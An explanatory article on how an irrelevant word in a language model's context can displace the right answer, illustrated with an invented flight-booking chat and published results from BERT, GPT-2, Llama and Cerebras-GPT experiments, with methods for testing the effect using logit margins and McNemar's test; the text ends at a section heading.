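# When a word in the context displaces the right value in a language model's answer

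## What happens when a mentioned word displaces the right value

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in the text it has received. Words in that text influence the prediction whether or not they are relevant to the question, and sometimes the model gives one of them as its answer instead of the right one. The model can seem to have misunderstood the question or not to know the answer, yet it may answer correctly once the irrelevant word is removed.

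In an invented booking chat, a user says her sister flew business last month and disliked the food, then asks the assistant to book the cheapest seat on Friday for herself. The assistant enters "business" in the form's cabin field. Given the same request in a new chat that doesn't mention the sister, it enters "economy".

The *context* is everything the model receives before it answers, including the remark about the sister. The *query* is the part of the input that asks for the answer, here the request for the cheapest seat. A *value* is a possible answer for a field or question; the cabin field might accept economy, premium economy, business or first. Nobody in the chat says "economy", so the model has to infer it from "cheapest seat". The *mapping* is this step from what someone said to the value it stands for. The *right value*, here economy, is the one that answers the query when the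 model interprets it correctly. The *mentioned value*, here business, appears in the context and competes for the field but does not answer the query.

The filled-in form isn't enough to tell why the model wrote "business". The model may have mapped the request to the wrong value, taking the sister's flight as a hint that the user wanted the cheapest seat in business class. Or it may have correctly worked out that the value was economy, but "business", which was already in the context, scored higher. These two errors need different fixes, and telling them apart requires knowing a little about how a model chooses a word.

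### From text to a scored word

Models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each model cuts text up in its own way: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a paper on a tool that lets non-experts look inside such models. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the *logit*. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

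pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again for the next one.

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. The softmax denominator is the same for both tokens and cancels when we subtract their log probabilities, which leaves log p(right) − log p(mentioned) = z(right) − z(mentioned). This difference is the *margin*.

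Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without the remark about the sister, "economy" has a logit of 7 and "business" a logit of 6. The margin is 1, so "economy" is about 2.7 times as likely as "business". Adding the remark raises the logit of "business" to 8 and leaves "economy" at 7. The margin is now −1, so the odds are reversed and the model enters "business" on the form. The *margin loss* is the drop in the margin, which here is 2. The odds can reverse this way without any change in how the model handles "cheapest seat".

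These networks are transformers, stacks of layers that keep a running state, called the *residual stream*, for every position in the text. Each part of the network reads from this state and adds its output back, and the final state at the last position produces the logits. Because the parts contribute by addition, one can split the difference between two logits into the direct contribution of each part, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

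An *attention head* carries information from one position to another. It assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, then writes a weighted mixture of information from those positions into the current residual stream. When the model reaches the cabin field, one head may bring in information from "cheapest" while another brings in information from "business".

*Ablation* means switching off part of a network, usually by setting its output to zero, to see what changes. A large change suggests that the part mattered. Ferrando and colleagues caution that zeroing an output can push the network into states unlike those it normally occupies, so the result may be misleading.

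*Activation patching* replaces an internal state with the one from another run. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They run both sentences, then rerun the Colosseum sentence with one state copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts from Rome to Paris, that state held enough information to change it.

A *linear readout*, or probe, is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover information, such as which cabin the query calls for, from a model's internal states. If the probe works, the information is present in the state, but researchers need an intervention such as patching to determine whether the model uses it.

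### Borrowed words

Much of the vocabulary for this failure comes from psychology, and some of it fits badly. *Semantic priming* means that people respond faster to a word after a related one. *The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming* describes the lexical decision task as the most common of several tests for it. Participants see a string of letters and decide whether it is a real word, and they recognise "nurse" sooner after "doctor". Researchers have directly replicated effects of this type many times, according to *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, which is itself about a different and much less reliable effect that is also called priming. The lexical decision task shows that a related word speeds up responses, not that it makes people answer "doctor" when the screen shows "nurse".

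The *Stroop task* is closer in shape to the booking error. A person has to name the colour of the ink in which a word appears, and the word "red" in blue ink makes people slower and more error-prone than a neutral word does. Here a printed word competes with the right answer, and the person knows perfectly well what the task is. (Researchers have since built Stroop-style tests for language models.)

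*Lexical entrainment* is the term used in the study of dialogue for speakers adopting each other's words for things, which keeps it clear what they are talking about. If the user says "coach" and the assistant repeats it, both mean economy and the booking is correct. "Lexical priming" would be a confusing name for the booking error because the term already has a meaning in corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of text. The British linguist Michael Hoey used it for the theory that every encounter with a word or phrase prepares a speaker to recognise and reproduce it, along with the words and grammar that usually accompany it. Hoey was explaining habits that build up over years of reading and listening, whereas in the booking error a single remark changes a single answer.

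In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) coined a newer term, *contextual entrainment*, for a language model's tendency to give higher scores to tokens that have already appeared in its context, whether or not they are relevant. They disclaim any link to lexical entrainment, the entrainment of brain rhythms or human cognition in general. It is the safest of these terms because it refers only to a pattern in the model's output, which anyone with access to the logits can check for.

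Two similar failures have different causes. A model can defer to a user's opinion only if the user has given one, and the user who mentions her sister's flight has given no opinion about which seat is cheapest. A document conflicts with stored knowledge when it contradicts what the model learned in training about what the user is asking, but the mention of the sister's flight contradicts nothing.

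### Early experiments with BERT and GPT-2

Researchers noticed the effect before chat assistants existed. The first large test used BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in a blank in a sentence using the words on both sides of it. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) collected fill-in-the-blank questions that the larger version, BERT-large, answered correctly. They then put a wrong word, which they called a *misprime*, and a question mark in front of each one. BERT-large ranks Plato first for "Platonism is named after ___". With "Cicero?" in front, it ranks Cicero first and Plato second.

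Some of these answers had only a narrow lead to begin with. For Anatoly Alexine's birthplace, BERT-large gave Moscow a log-probability of −1.2 and Kiev −1.6, a margin of 0.4. With "Kiev?" in front, Kiev rose to nearly 0 (near certainty) and Moscow fell to −6.1. The margin fell by about 6.5, far more than was needed to flip the answer. Other answers did not change. The model still called the Quran a religious text after "Secular?" and still, by a small margin, called a beagle a dog after "Pigeon?".

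The kind of word mattered a lot. Kassner and Schütze tried random words ("Dinosaurs?" before a question about where Munich is), right answers to other questions of the same type ("Somalia?"), and near misses, which were wrong answers that BERT-large had ranked highly for that question ("Prussia?"). They also tried putting 20 short neutral sentences, such as "Good to know.", between the near miss and the question. The table gives the percentage of BERT-large's previously correct answers that became wrong. It leaves out two small groups of questions, on birth dates and places of death.

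| Questions | Number | Random word | Answer to a similar question | Near miss | Near miss, 20 sentences earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata facts, many subjects sharing one answer | 7,034 | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| Wikidata facts, several right answers possible | 2,774 | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| Wikidata facts, one subject to one answer | 661 | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| Places of birth | 386 | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
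| Common-sense facts | 146 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |
| Reading-comprehension questions | 51 | 33.3 | not tested | 68.6 | 60.8 |

Kassner and Schütze write that the 20 sentences "did not lessen the effect of the prime much". That is right for birthplaces but hard to reconcile with the results for the two largest groups, where the loss fell by 15 to 19 points. When all eight groups are pooled by size, the loss falls from about 60% to about 44%, so distance removed roughly a quarter of the effect. The distance was also modest, since the longest inserted stretch was 89 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph.

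They also take the results with random words as a sign that a misprime does not confuse the model merely by being there. That is slightly too strong, since even random words made BERT-large lose more than a fifth of its correct answers in the pooled figures. Part of that drop may come from the test's design, because the model had originally got every question right and any disturbance could only lower its score.

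Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, avoided this problem by always inserting a word and changing only whether it was related to the target. They took 2,112 sets of words from a large collection of human priming experiments. For example, they compared the probability BERT gave the target "pilot" in a sentence such as "I want to become a ___" after "airplane" with the probability it gave after "table". Their measure is the surprisal of the target (−log₂ of its probability) after the unrelated word, minus its surprisal after the related word. A score of 1 means that "airplane" makes "pilot" twice as likely as "table" does.

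BERT showed priming in this sense, mostly when the sentence did little to narrow down the missing word. Misra and colleagues scored each sentence from 0 to 1 by the average probability that the two sizes of BERT gave to their most probable word for the blank. Priming shrank as this score rose. They also applied a stricter test, in which the related word had to make the target more likely than either an unrelated word or no added word did. In sentences scoring above about 0.7, the smaller BERT, with a single word added before the sentence, passed this test in fewer than half of the cases. In many of the rest, the related word lowered the target's probability.

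Their two examples of harm differ in whether the inserted word becomes the answer, which matters for the booking chat. One sentence describes a young artist who spends many hours a day on some activity. After the unrelated word "champagne", BERT-large gives "painting" a probability of 0.79. After "drawing", it gives "drawing" 0.88 and "painting" 0.10. The inserted word fits the blank, much as "business" fits the cabin field, and becomes the top answer. In the other sentence, someone cooks eggs, a missing item and toast. After "meteorite", BERT-large gives "bacon" a probability of 0.78. After "pork", "bacon" drops out of the top five and "eggs", "potatoes" and "tea" move up, but "pork" never becomes the answer.

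So a very specific request does not guarantee the right value. "The cheapest seat" leaves little doubt about the answer, and extra words generally affect BERT less in such contexts, so another word in the request should have less effect. But the exceptions to that trend include words that could themselves fill the blank, such as a second cabin class.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, writes text from left to right, as chat models do and BERT does not. It completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". When the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" comes first, it answers "Chicago", although the added sentence is true and would not change a person's answer. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and calls the effect context hijacking.

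Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on nearly 22,000 factual prompts, each with a true answer and a false one. Before each prompt they put an instruction naming the false answer, such as "Do not think of Guam", and counted how often the model then rated the false answer above the true one. The count rose in GPT-2, Google's Gemma and Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, and it rose further when they repeated the instruction up to five times. Naming the true answer instead ("Do not think of Paris") made the models more accurate. This reversal is good evidence that the named word affected the answers much more than the "do not" did. However, the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions was somewhat sensitive to "not", and LLaMA-2-7B needed a more elaborate context than the Chicago sentence before it stopped answering "Paris". Jiang and colleagues tested only open models, and their only evidence about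 GPT-4 was a similar-looking error in OpenAI's technical report.

The query itself can also contain a negation. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, gave models two-choice questions such as who does *not* make the iPhone, where guessing scores 50%. When the models had to answer at once, with no worked examples, the smallest of the original GPT-3 models scored 54% and the largest 33%. The larger models knew more facts and gave them as though the "not" were absent. Putting "Apple?" in front of the question made this decline with size steeper. The strongest model in OpenAI's next GPT-3 series did better, scoring 71% when it answered at once and 98% when it saw worked examples and wrote out its reasoning. Both scores are for questions without a misprime such as "Apple?".

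Zhang and colleagues kept misprimed questions out of their published dataset because such prompts might be rare in real use. Questions preceded by a bare "Apple?" probably are rare, but passing mentions of another cabin class aren't rare in conversations about flights.

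## Testing whether a mentioned word caused the error

The simplest test is to run the request again without the remark about the sister, changing nothing else. If the assistant now enters "economy", the remark probably contributed to the error, but this isn't certain, because a model may change its answer after almost any edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, it changed 14.1%. Without the paraphrases, the result would have looked like evidence that the model was sensitive to gender. A test of a mentioned word also needs a comparison with other edits.

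### Running the test

1. Save the whole input that led to the error, including any standing instructions, the earlier turns and the description of the form.
2. Write down the right value and the mentioned value, and check that the mention has no bearing on the query.
3. Run the query with and without the mention. Keep its wording identical, and use the same version of the model with the same settings.
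4. Replace the mention with an unrelated sentence of the same length, and then with a random word.
5. Repeat all of this with other requests and other wordings.

The table shows how the versions might look for the invented booking chat. The same request, "Book me the cheapest seat on Friday", follows each one.

| Version | Text before the request | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | none | The answer to the bare request |
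| Mention | My sister flew business last month and disliked the food. | The suspected cause |
| Unrelated sentence | My sister painted kitchens last month and disliked the work. | Whether any added sentence has the same effect |
| Random word | Promotion. | Whether a stray word has the same effect |
| Value alone | Business. | Whether the word is enough without the story |
| Different value | My sister flew first last month and disliked the food. | Whether the error follows the word |

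The last two rows are optional, but they take little effort. If the assistant enters "first" after the remark about flying first, general confusion about the request is an unlikely explanation.

The control needs to be about as long as the mention because longer edits change more answers. Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, paraphrases that altered between 5% and 60% of the tokens in a patient's description. The share of changed answers about whether the patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14% as the edits grew. A control much shorter than the mention would therefore make the mention look more harmful than it is.

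Removing the mention also means removing any assistant reply that repeats it, such as "Sorry to hear business class was a letdown". If the form's description lists the permitted values, "business" and "economy" are in the context in every version, and the test measures the effect of one more mention.

Including an edit that ought to change the answer can also help, because it shows whether the test can detect an effect at all. In the booking chat, this could be a request for a business seat. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The 8-billion-parameter Llama changed its answer 87% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter version 96%.

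### Shift, margin and margin loss

If the model's logits are available, they show how far the mention moved each value, even when the answer stayed the same. The *token shift* is the change in one token's logit when the mention is added, as Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, define it:

shift(t) = z(t with the mention) − z(t without it)

In the same notation, the margin and the margin loss are:

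margin = z(right) − z(mentioned)

margin loss = margin without the mention − margin with it

Rearranging the terms gives margin loss = shift(mentioned) − shift(right). The loss is positive when the mentioned value gains more than the right one, or falls less.

Suppose the form accepts only economy, business and premium, and the model gives them these invented logits:

| | Economy | Business | Premium | Margin |
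|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without the mention | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Logit with the mention | 5.8 | 6.5 | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| Shift | −0.2 | +3.5 | 0.0 | |
| Probability without the mention | .94 | .05 | .02 | |
| Probability with the mention | .33 | .66 | .01 | |

The margin loss is 3.0 − (−0.7) = 3.7. Economy is about 20 times as likely as business without the mention, but business is about twice as likely as economy with it. The odds shift toward business by a factor of about 40 (e^3.7).

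Nearly all of the margin loss seems to come from the rise in the logit for business, since the logit for economy falls by only 0.2. This reading needs some caution, because all the logits can rise or fall together between runs without affecting the answer, which depends only on the differences between them. Premium stays at 2.0 here, which suggests that this did not happen. Log-probabilities would divide the same loss differently, with business gaining about 2.7 and economy losing about 1.0, because a gain for one value takes probability from the others. The total is 3.7 either way, so the margin loss is safer to report than either change alone.

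The tester next compares this drop in the margin with the drops from the controls. If the unrelated sentence lowers the margin from 3.0 to 2.6, then adding any sentence accounts for about 0.4 of the drop, and the other 3.3 comes from what the remark contains. If "Business." alone lowers the margin by 2.9, the word causes most of the drop even without the story. With many requests, the tester can subtract the control's drop from the mention's drop for each request and run a paired t-test on the differences.

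A large loss shows that mentioning the word changed the model's preference, but not whether it changed the mapping or only the competition between the two words.

### The experiments of Niu and colleagues

Niu and colleagues ran the comparison on a large scale in their paper describing contextual entrainment. Their questions came from LRE, a collection of more than 10,000 items that each link a subject to an answer through a relation, as "capital" links Canada to Ottawa. They used 15 of the 47 relations, leaving out some that were too obscure for the models, such as the archenemies of superheroes.

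One of their queries asks what colour mangoes are on the inside, and the right answer is orange. They put one of four kinds of context in front of it:

- a related fact, that bananas are white on the inside
- an unrelated fact, that the capital of Canada is Ottawa
- a random token, such as "Promotion", from a collection of American English texts
- a counterfactual statement, that bananas are green on the inside

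They then compared the scores of "orange" and of the word in the context (such as "white" or "Ottawa") with their scores after the bare query. They did this for five models: GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only one trained to follow instructions.

Mentioning a token raised its probability in every model and with every kind of context. Niu and colleagues write that such tokens typically start with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and that a mention can multiply it by 10 to 100. Their averages for unrelated facts and random tokens fit this range. After a related fact, the probability rises less, roughly four- to sevenfold, but it starts higher, at around 0.5%, and ends between 2% and 5%.

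The random tokens provide the strongest evidence. Their average logit rose by between 1.4 (in GPT-2 XL) and 4.3 (in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). "Promotion", for example, has nothing to do with mangoes, so neither grammar nor knowledge of fruit can explain why its logit would rise.

The next table gives the average margin between the right answer and the mentioned token, without and with the context, calculated from the average logits that Niu and colleagues report.

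| Model | Related fact | Unrelated fact | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 4.99 → 2.72 | 10.71 → 6.02 | 10.88 → 9.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.23 → 4.33 | 11.54 → 7.43 | 11.11 → 7.04 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.57 → 3.78 | 11.14 → 6.58 | 10.88 → 5.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.78 → 4.45 | 13.63 → 7.49 | 13.50 → 8.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.11 → 5.56 | 13.55 → 9.06 | 13.08 → 7.78 |

Unrelated facts reduce the right answer's margin more than related ones do in all five models, but related facts leave the right answer with the smallest lead. "Ottawa" starts so far behind "orange" that it can gain a lot and still be far behind, while "white" is a plausible colour for a fruit before anyone mentions it. In a conversation about flights, a second cabin class is like "white" because it is also plausible before it is mentioned.

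All of these average margins remain positive, so a typical mention did not overturn a typical answer. An answer can still change if its margin was small to begin with or the mention reduces it by an unusually large amount. In Llama-3.1-8B, a related fact cut the average margin from 5.69 to 1.82 for questions about which continent a landmark is on, and from 5.74 to 0.90 for questions about which constellation a star belongs to. Niu and colleagues show that the model correctly answers which continent Greece is on, but ranks "Asia" first after the sentence "Japan is in Asia".

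Related context can also help the right answer. It raised the right answer's average probability from .39 to .47 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from .27 to .43 in the instruction-tuned version. Niu and colleagues explain this with the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations include "love" and "football", but after a sentence about the primary language of Russia, they become "Spanish" and similar words. The added sentence indicates what sort of answer the query calls for. Unrelated facts and random tokens don't, and they mostly lowered the right answer's logit a little.

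Whether a related fact raises the right answer's logit depends on the relation. In the detailed results for Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the logit in 10 of 16 relations and lowered it in 6, but the right answer's margin over the mentioned word fell in all 16. For capital cities, the right answer's average probability rose from .83 to .91 while its margin over the mentioned city fell from 10.94 to 8.08. Both cities had gained at the expense of other words. Someone who recorded only the right answer's probability would miss the drop in margin and conclude that the mention was purely helpful.

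False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Before the question about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised "Asia". In these experiments the false statement is about a different subject from the query, so it doesn't answer the query. The results aren't interchangeable with those of Kukreja and colleagues, who use the term "counterfactual context" differently. They tell the model that Germany's capital is Munich and then ask for Germany's capital, so a model that answers "Munich" may simply be treating that statement as fact.

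One of the false statements also shows the value of recording more than two tokens. Niu and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B that Germany's capital is Moscow, then asked it for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" ranked second among the possible next tokens, although it appears nowhere in the prompt, and "Moscow" ranked fourth.

The main weakness of the design is that the baseline has no context. Any extra text might make a model less certain, which would lower the probability of likely answers and raise that of unlikely ones. A baseline with a sentence of equal length that mentions a different word would separate this from the effect of the particular word mentioned. The p-values, all below 0.0001, are also weaker evidence than they look, because the prompts reuse the same facts (24 countries supply all the questions about capitals). The consistency of the results across five models and many relations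 is better evidence.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found a similar loss with new material. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 19 relations, each time mentioning a true fact about another subject, such as Tokyo being the capital of Japan before a question about China's capital. The average margin loss was 3.86, against 3.33 for related facts in the data of Niu and colleagues. However, Zheng and Shi kept only cases in which the right answer led without the mention and the mention reduced its margin by at least 0.5. That left 1,722 of 2,280 test prompts, so 3.86 overstates the average effect. The filter suits their purpose, which was to test a repair, but cases chosen this way are a poor basis for estimating how common the problem is.

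### Values of several tokens

"Premium economy" takes at least two tokens in most models, and even "economy" may take more than one. Raw logits are no longer enough, because each token of the value has its own softmax denominator and these don't cancel. The usual solution is to add up the log-probabilities of the tokens, each one given the input and the tokens before it:

score(v) = Σᵢ log p(vᵢ | input, v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁)

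This sum is the log-probability that the model writes exactly that value. It tends to favour short values because each additional token lowers it, as Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* A common correction is to divide the sum by the number of tokens or characters.

Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens can overcorrect for length. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, compared verb forms such as "admire", which is one token in the small Pythia models, with "admires", which is two. After the early stages of training, the average per token was always higher for the two-token form, even where the one-token form was grammatically correct, probably because the end of a word is easy to predict from its beginning. The same could happen in a cabin field. Suppose "premium"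 has a log-probability of −4.0, "economy" after "premium" has −0.1, and "business" has −3.0. Business ranks above premium economy by the sum (−3.0 against −4.1) but below it by the average (−3.0 against −2.05).

The plain sum is the better choice for the margin loss. The test compares each value with itself in two runs, so the number of tokens stays the same and a fixed bias towards short values cancels. Qian and colleagues also discuss a correction that subtracts the log-probability the value has without any question in front of it. This cancels too, because the subtracted amount is the same with and without the mention. Averaging per token doesn't cancel, and it distorts the loss because it halves the shift of a two-token value but leaves the shift of a one-token value unchanged.

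Whether the answer changes is a separate question. A model writes one token at a time, so the first token at which two values differ often decides between them. It therefore makes sense to report the margin at that token as well as the margin between the sums. The value must also be written exactly as the model would write it. *Inside-Out* (2025), a paper on facts that models know but fail to state, recommends building the scored text to match what the model would have generated, including the special tokens around the answer. In a form, even a space or a quotation mark before "economy" can change how the model divides it into tokens.

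### When only the text is visible

These scores aren't available for many commercial models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, ranks answers by log-probability for open-weight models but has to rely on written answers for closed ones. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message from OpenAI's interface: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, on Google's forum, that the newer models don't return log-probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

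The alternative is to sample answers repeatedly and count how often they change. One rerun isn't enough. In the booking example, an assistant sampling straight from the probabilities would enter "economy" about a third of the time even with the remark in place, so someone who deleted the remark, tried once and got "economy" might have got it anyway.

A better version of the test uses many requests. Suppose a tester writes 60 bookings that differ in route, date and wording, and runs each with and without a mention of business class. The tester samples each version several times and keeps the most frequent answer. Adding the mention changes the answer from economy to business in 14 bookings, changes it from business to economy in 3, and leaves it the same in 43.

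McNemar's test is designed for pairs like these. Pairs with the same answer in both runs say nothing about the direction of the effect, so the test sets them aside, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, explains. If the mention made no difference, each of the 17 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other. The question is then how often 17 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3:

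p = 2 × [C(17,0) + C(17,1) + C(17,2) + C(17,3)] / 2¹⁷ = 2 × 834 / 131,072 ≈ .013

C(17,k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of 17. This is the exact form of the test, which *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses when there are fewer than 25 flips. Otherwise it uses an approximation. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, 2013) consider the exact form too cautious and prefer the mid-p test, a variant that counts only half the probability of the observed split. For 14 against 3, the mid-p test gives a p-value of about .008.

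Even a small effect can have a small p-value. *FutureBench* (2026), a test of how models handle false passages, compared two prompts on 902 questions. Switching from one prompt to the other led DeepSeek-V3 to adopt the false answer in 22 cases and drop it in 5 (p = .002), but the rate of false answers rose by only 1.9 percentage points. In the 60 invented bookings, the difference is 11 bookings, or about 18 percentage points.

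The pairs have to be real. If the tester samples one chat 100 times with the mention and 100 times without it, nothing links the first run of one set to the first run of the other. That design calls for a test for two independent groups, such as Fisher's exact test, and the result applies only to that chat. The tester should also keep the requests that the model got wrong without the mention. McNemar's test needs them because only they can change from wrong to right when the mention is added. The BERT experiments of Kassner and Schütze were limited because they left such requests out.

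The unrelated sentence is as necessary here as it is with logits. Yang and colleagues examined 24 combinations of model, medical question and type of edit. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling of the unchanged prompt did, but in 12 of those 14 the effect did not stand out from that of a paraphrase of similar size. For the bookings, this means running McNemar's test a second time, with the version containing the unrelated sentence in place of the version with no mention. Flips to a third value, such as premium, are worth counting separately, because many of them would suggest that the extra text disturbs the model in general.

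### Ways the test misleads

Sometimes the mentioned word is relevant to the query. If the user had said that her employer pays for business class on long flights, "the cheapest seat" might well mean the cheapest business seat. Removing that sentence would change her request, so a different answer would be correct. The Argentina example is a milder case, since the added sentence makes the query clearer without containing an answer. One way to check is to show the complete conversation to a few people who don't know about the error and ask them which cabin the user wants.

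One phrasing can produce an effect that another does not. The model may treat "my sister flew business" and "my sister was in business class" differently, even though they contain the same value, and the same goes for "cheapest seat" and "lowest fare". Qian and colleagues compared ways of scoring models during training and found that several prompts gave a more useful signal than one, in both small and larger models. Although they were studying training progress, the reason for using several prompts also applies here, since one prompt may have quirks that the others lack.

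A mention can shrink the margin for the right answer without changing accuracy. If mentioning business class reduces economy's lead from 3.0 to 0.4, economy is still the top answer, so a test that counts only top answers shows no change. A second mention might then be enough to change the answer. Yang and colleagues found such an effect when they asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the logit margin for "professor" by about 0.5, but most margins were far larger, so the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did.

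A test that finds no flips does not show that the mention is harmless, because the sample may be too small or the control may be more disruptive than intended. Yang and colleagues warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change a text's meaning, which makes the control more disruptive and a real effect harder to see. In a request for a cheap seat, a supposedly unrelated control sentence could cause the same problem if it mentions money.

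When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the mentioned word can influence the reasoning, which may already state the value before the model reaches the cabin field. Measuring the margin after one fixed piece of reasoning misses that influence, so each version needs several complete runs that include the reasoning.

A tester who tries enough mentions, wordings and fields will find a statistically significant result by chance. *FutureBench* names one comparison as its main test and treats the others as exploratory. Someone investigating the booking error could also choose one main test, and decide on the mention, the control and the number of requests before looking at any answers.

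## How strong the effect is and what changes it

In open-weight models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), a true remark about another subject lowers the right answer's average margin by 0.6 to 3.3, which divides the odds in its favour by about 2 to 28. The loss depends on the model family, on whether the developer trained the model to follow instructions, and on what the remark says. A margin of 8 in favour of "economy" will usually withstand such a mention, but a margin of 2 may not.

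### Model size and type of context

Kukreja and colleagues measured how much mentioning a word changes its logit in seven sizes of Cerebras-GPT, a family of open-weight models from the chip maker Cerebras. They put four kinds of text before factual queries such as "The capital of Germany is". The table compares the smallest model (111 million parameters) with the largest (13 billion). The last column gives the right answer's margin over the mentioned word when the text is included.

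| Text before the query | Shift of the mentioned word | Exponent | Margin loss | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement about the same subject ("The capital of Germany is Munich.") | 9.69 → 2.30 | −0.330 | 6.50 → 1.07 | −5.53 → 1.03 |
| True statement about another subject ("The capital of France is Paris.") | 7.06 → 3.90 | −0.135 | 5.71 → 0.55 | −4.09 → 4.37 |
| Unrelated true statement ("Dolphins are mammals.") | 3.02 → 4.61 | +0.091 | 2.97 → 4.44 | 3.33 → 5.96 |
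| Random word ("Telescope.") | 0.82 → 1.97 | +0.217 | 0.73 → 2.18 | 5.54 → 8.24 |

As the models grow, a mentioned word gains less from a statement on the topic of the query and more from text that has nothing to do with it. The exponents come from a *power law*, a curve of the form

E(N) = a × Nᵇ

where E is the shift, N is the number of parameters, a sets the overall height of the curve and b is the exponent. Doubling the size of the model multiplies the shift by 2ᵇ. For false statements this is about 0.80, so each doubling removes a fifth of the shift. For random words it is about 1.16.

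A power law fitted to the seven shifts for false statements gives E ≈ 4.83 × N^−0.33, where N is the number of parameters in billions. For the 13-billion model it predicts a shift of 2.07, close to the observed 2.30. The fit is worse for the 2.7-billion model, with a predicted shift of 3.48 and an observed shift of 2.46. The shifts for the three largest models are 2.46, 2.77 and 2.30, so they do not decline steadily. The curve describes the general trend among these small models, but it is unreliable for predicting the shift in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

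The shift for random words is more than twice as large in the largest model as in the smallest, and Kukreja and colleagues describe the largest models as twice as prone to copying arbitrary words. But the largest model is still less likely to answer with the random word, because it starts with a margin of 10.42, against 6.27 for the smallest, and has more left after the shift. The smallest model, by contrast, ranks "Paris" above "Berlin" on average after a true statement about France.

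Much of the improvement with true statements comes from a higher score for the right answer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the statement about France raises the score of the mentioned city by 3.90 and that of the right city by 3.34, so the margin between them barely changes. In the smallest model, the right city gains only 1.35. The larger models seem to make better use of the hint that the query calls for a capital.

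The same trends appear in Pythia, another family of open-weight models. As model size increases from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the shift falls from 4.85 to 2.06 for false statements and rises from 1.68 to 2.78 for random words. The exponents are −0.258 for false statements, −0.089 for true ones about another subject, +0.078 for unrelated ones and +0.156 for random words. The margins published for Pythia are less useful because they don't match the logits beside them. In the 12-billion model, a false statement raises the right answer's logit by 3.34 and the false answer's by 2.06, which should widen the margin by 1.28, but the same table lists a decrease of 0.77.

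Size alone doesn't predict the loss in another model family. A true statement about another subject lowers the margin of the 6.7-billion-parameter Cerebras model by 0.92, but Niu and colleagues found drops of 2.90 for Llama-2-7B and 3.33 for Llama-3.1-8B. Both teams built these prompts from the same collection of facts, so differences between the models probably explain much of the gap. The loss also doesn't shrink with size across the models that Niu and colleagues tested, since the margin of the smallest, GPT-2 XL, falls by only 2.27. The two papers' results agree better for random words, which lower the margin by 1.81 in GPT-2 XL and by between 4 and 5.3 in the Llama models.

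The size of the effect also depends on the kind of fact. Zheng and Shi sorted their 19 relations into four groups and found the largest average loss in Llama-3.1-8B for parts and wholes (4.77), followed by associations such as countries and capitals (3.92), categories (3.60) and attributes (2.69). Only 49% of the attribute prompts passed their filter, compared with 82% or more in the other groups. This could mean that mentions did less harm in attribute prompts or that the model knew fewer of the answers.

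A single word can be enough to distract a model. Niu and colleagues show that putting just "Asia." before the question about Greece's continent can distract Llama-3.1-8B, as can a sentence about Asia being the largest continent.

### How often the answer becomes wrong

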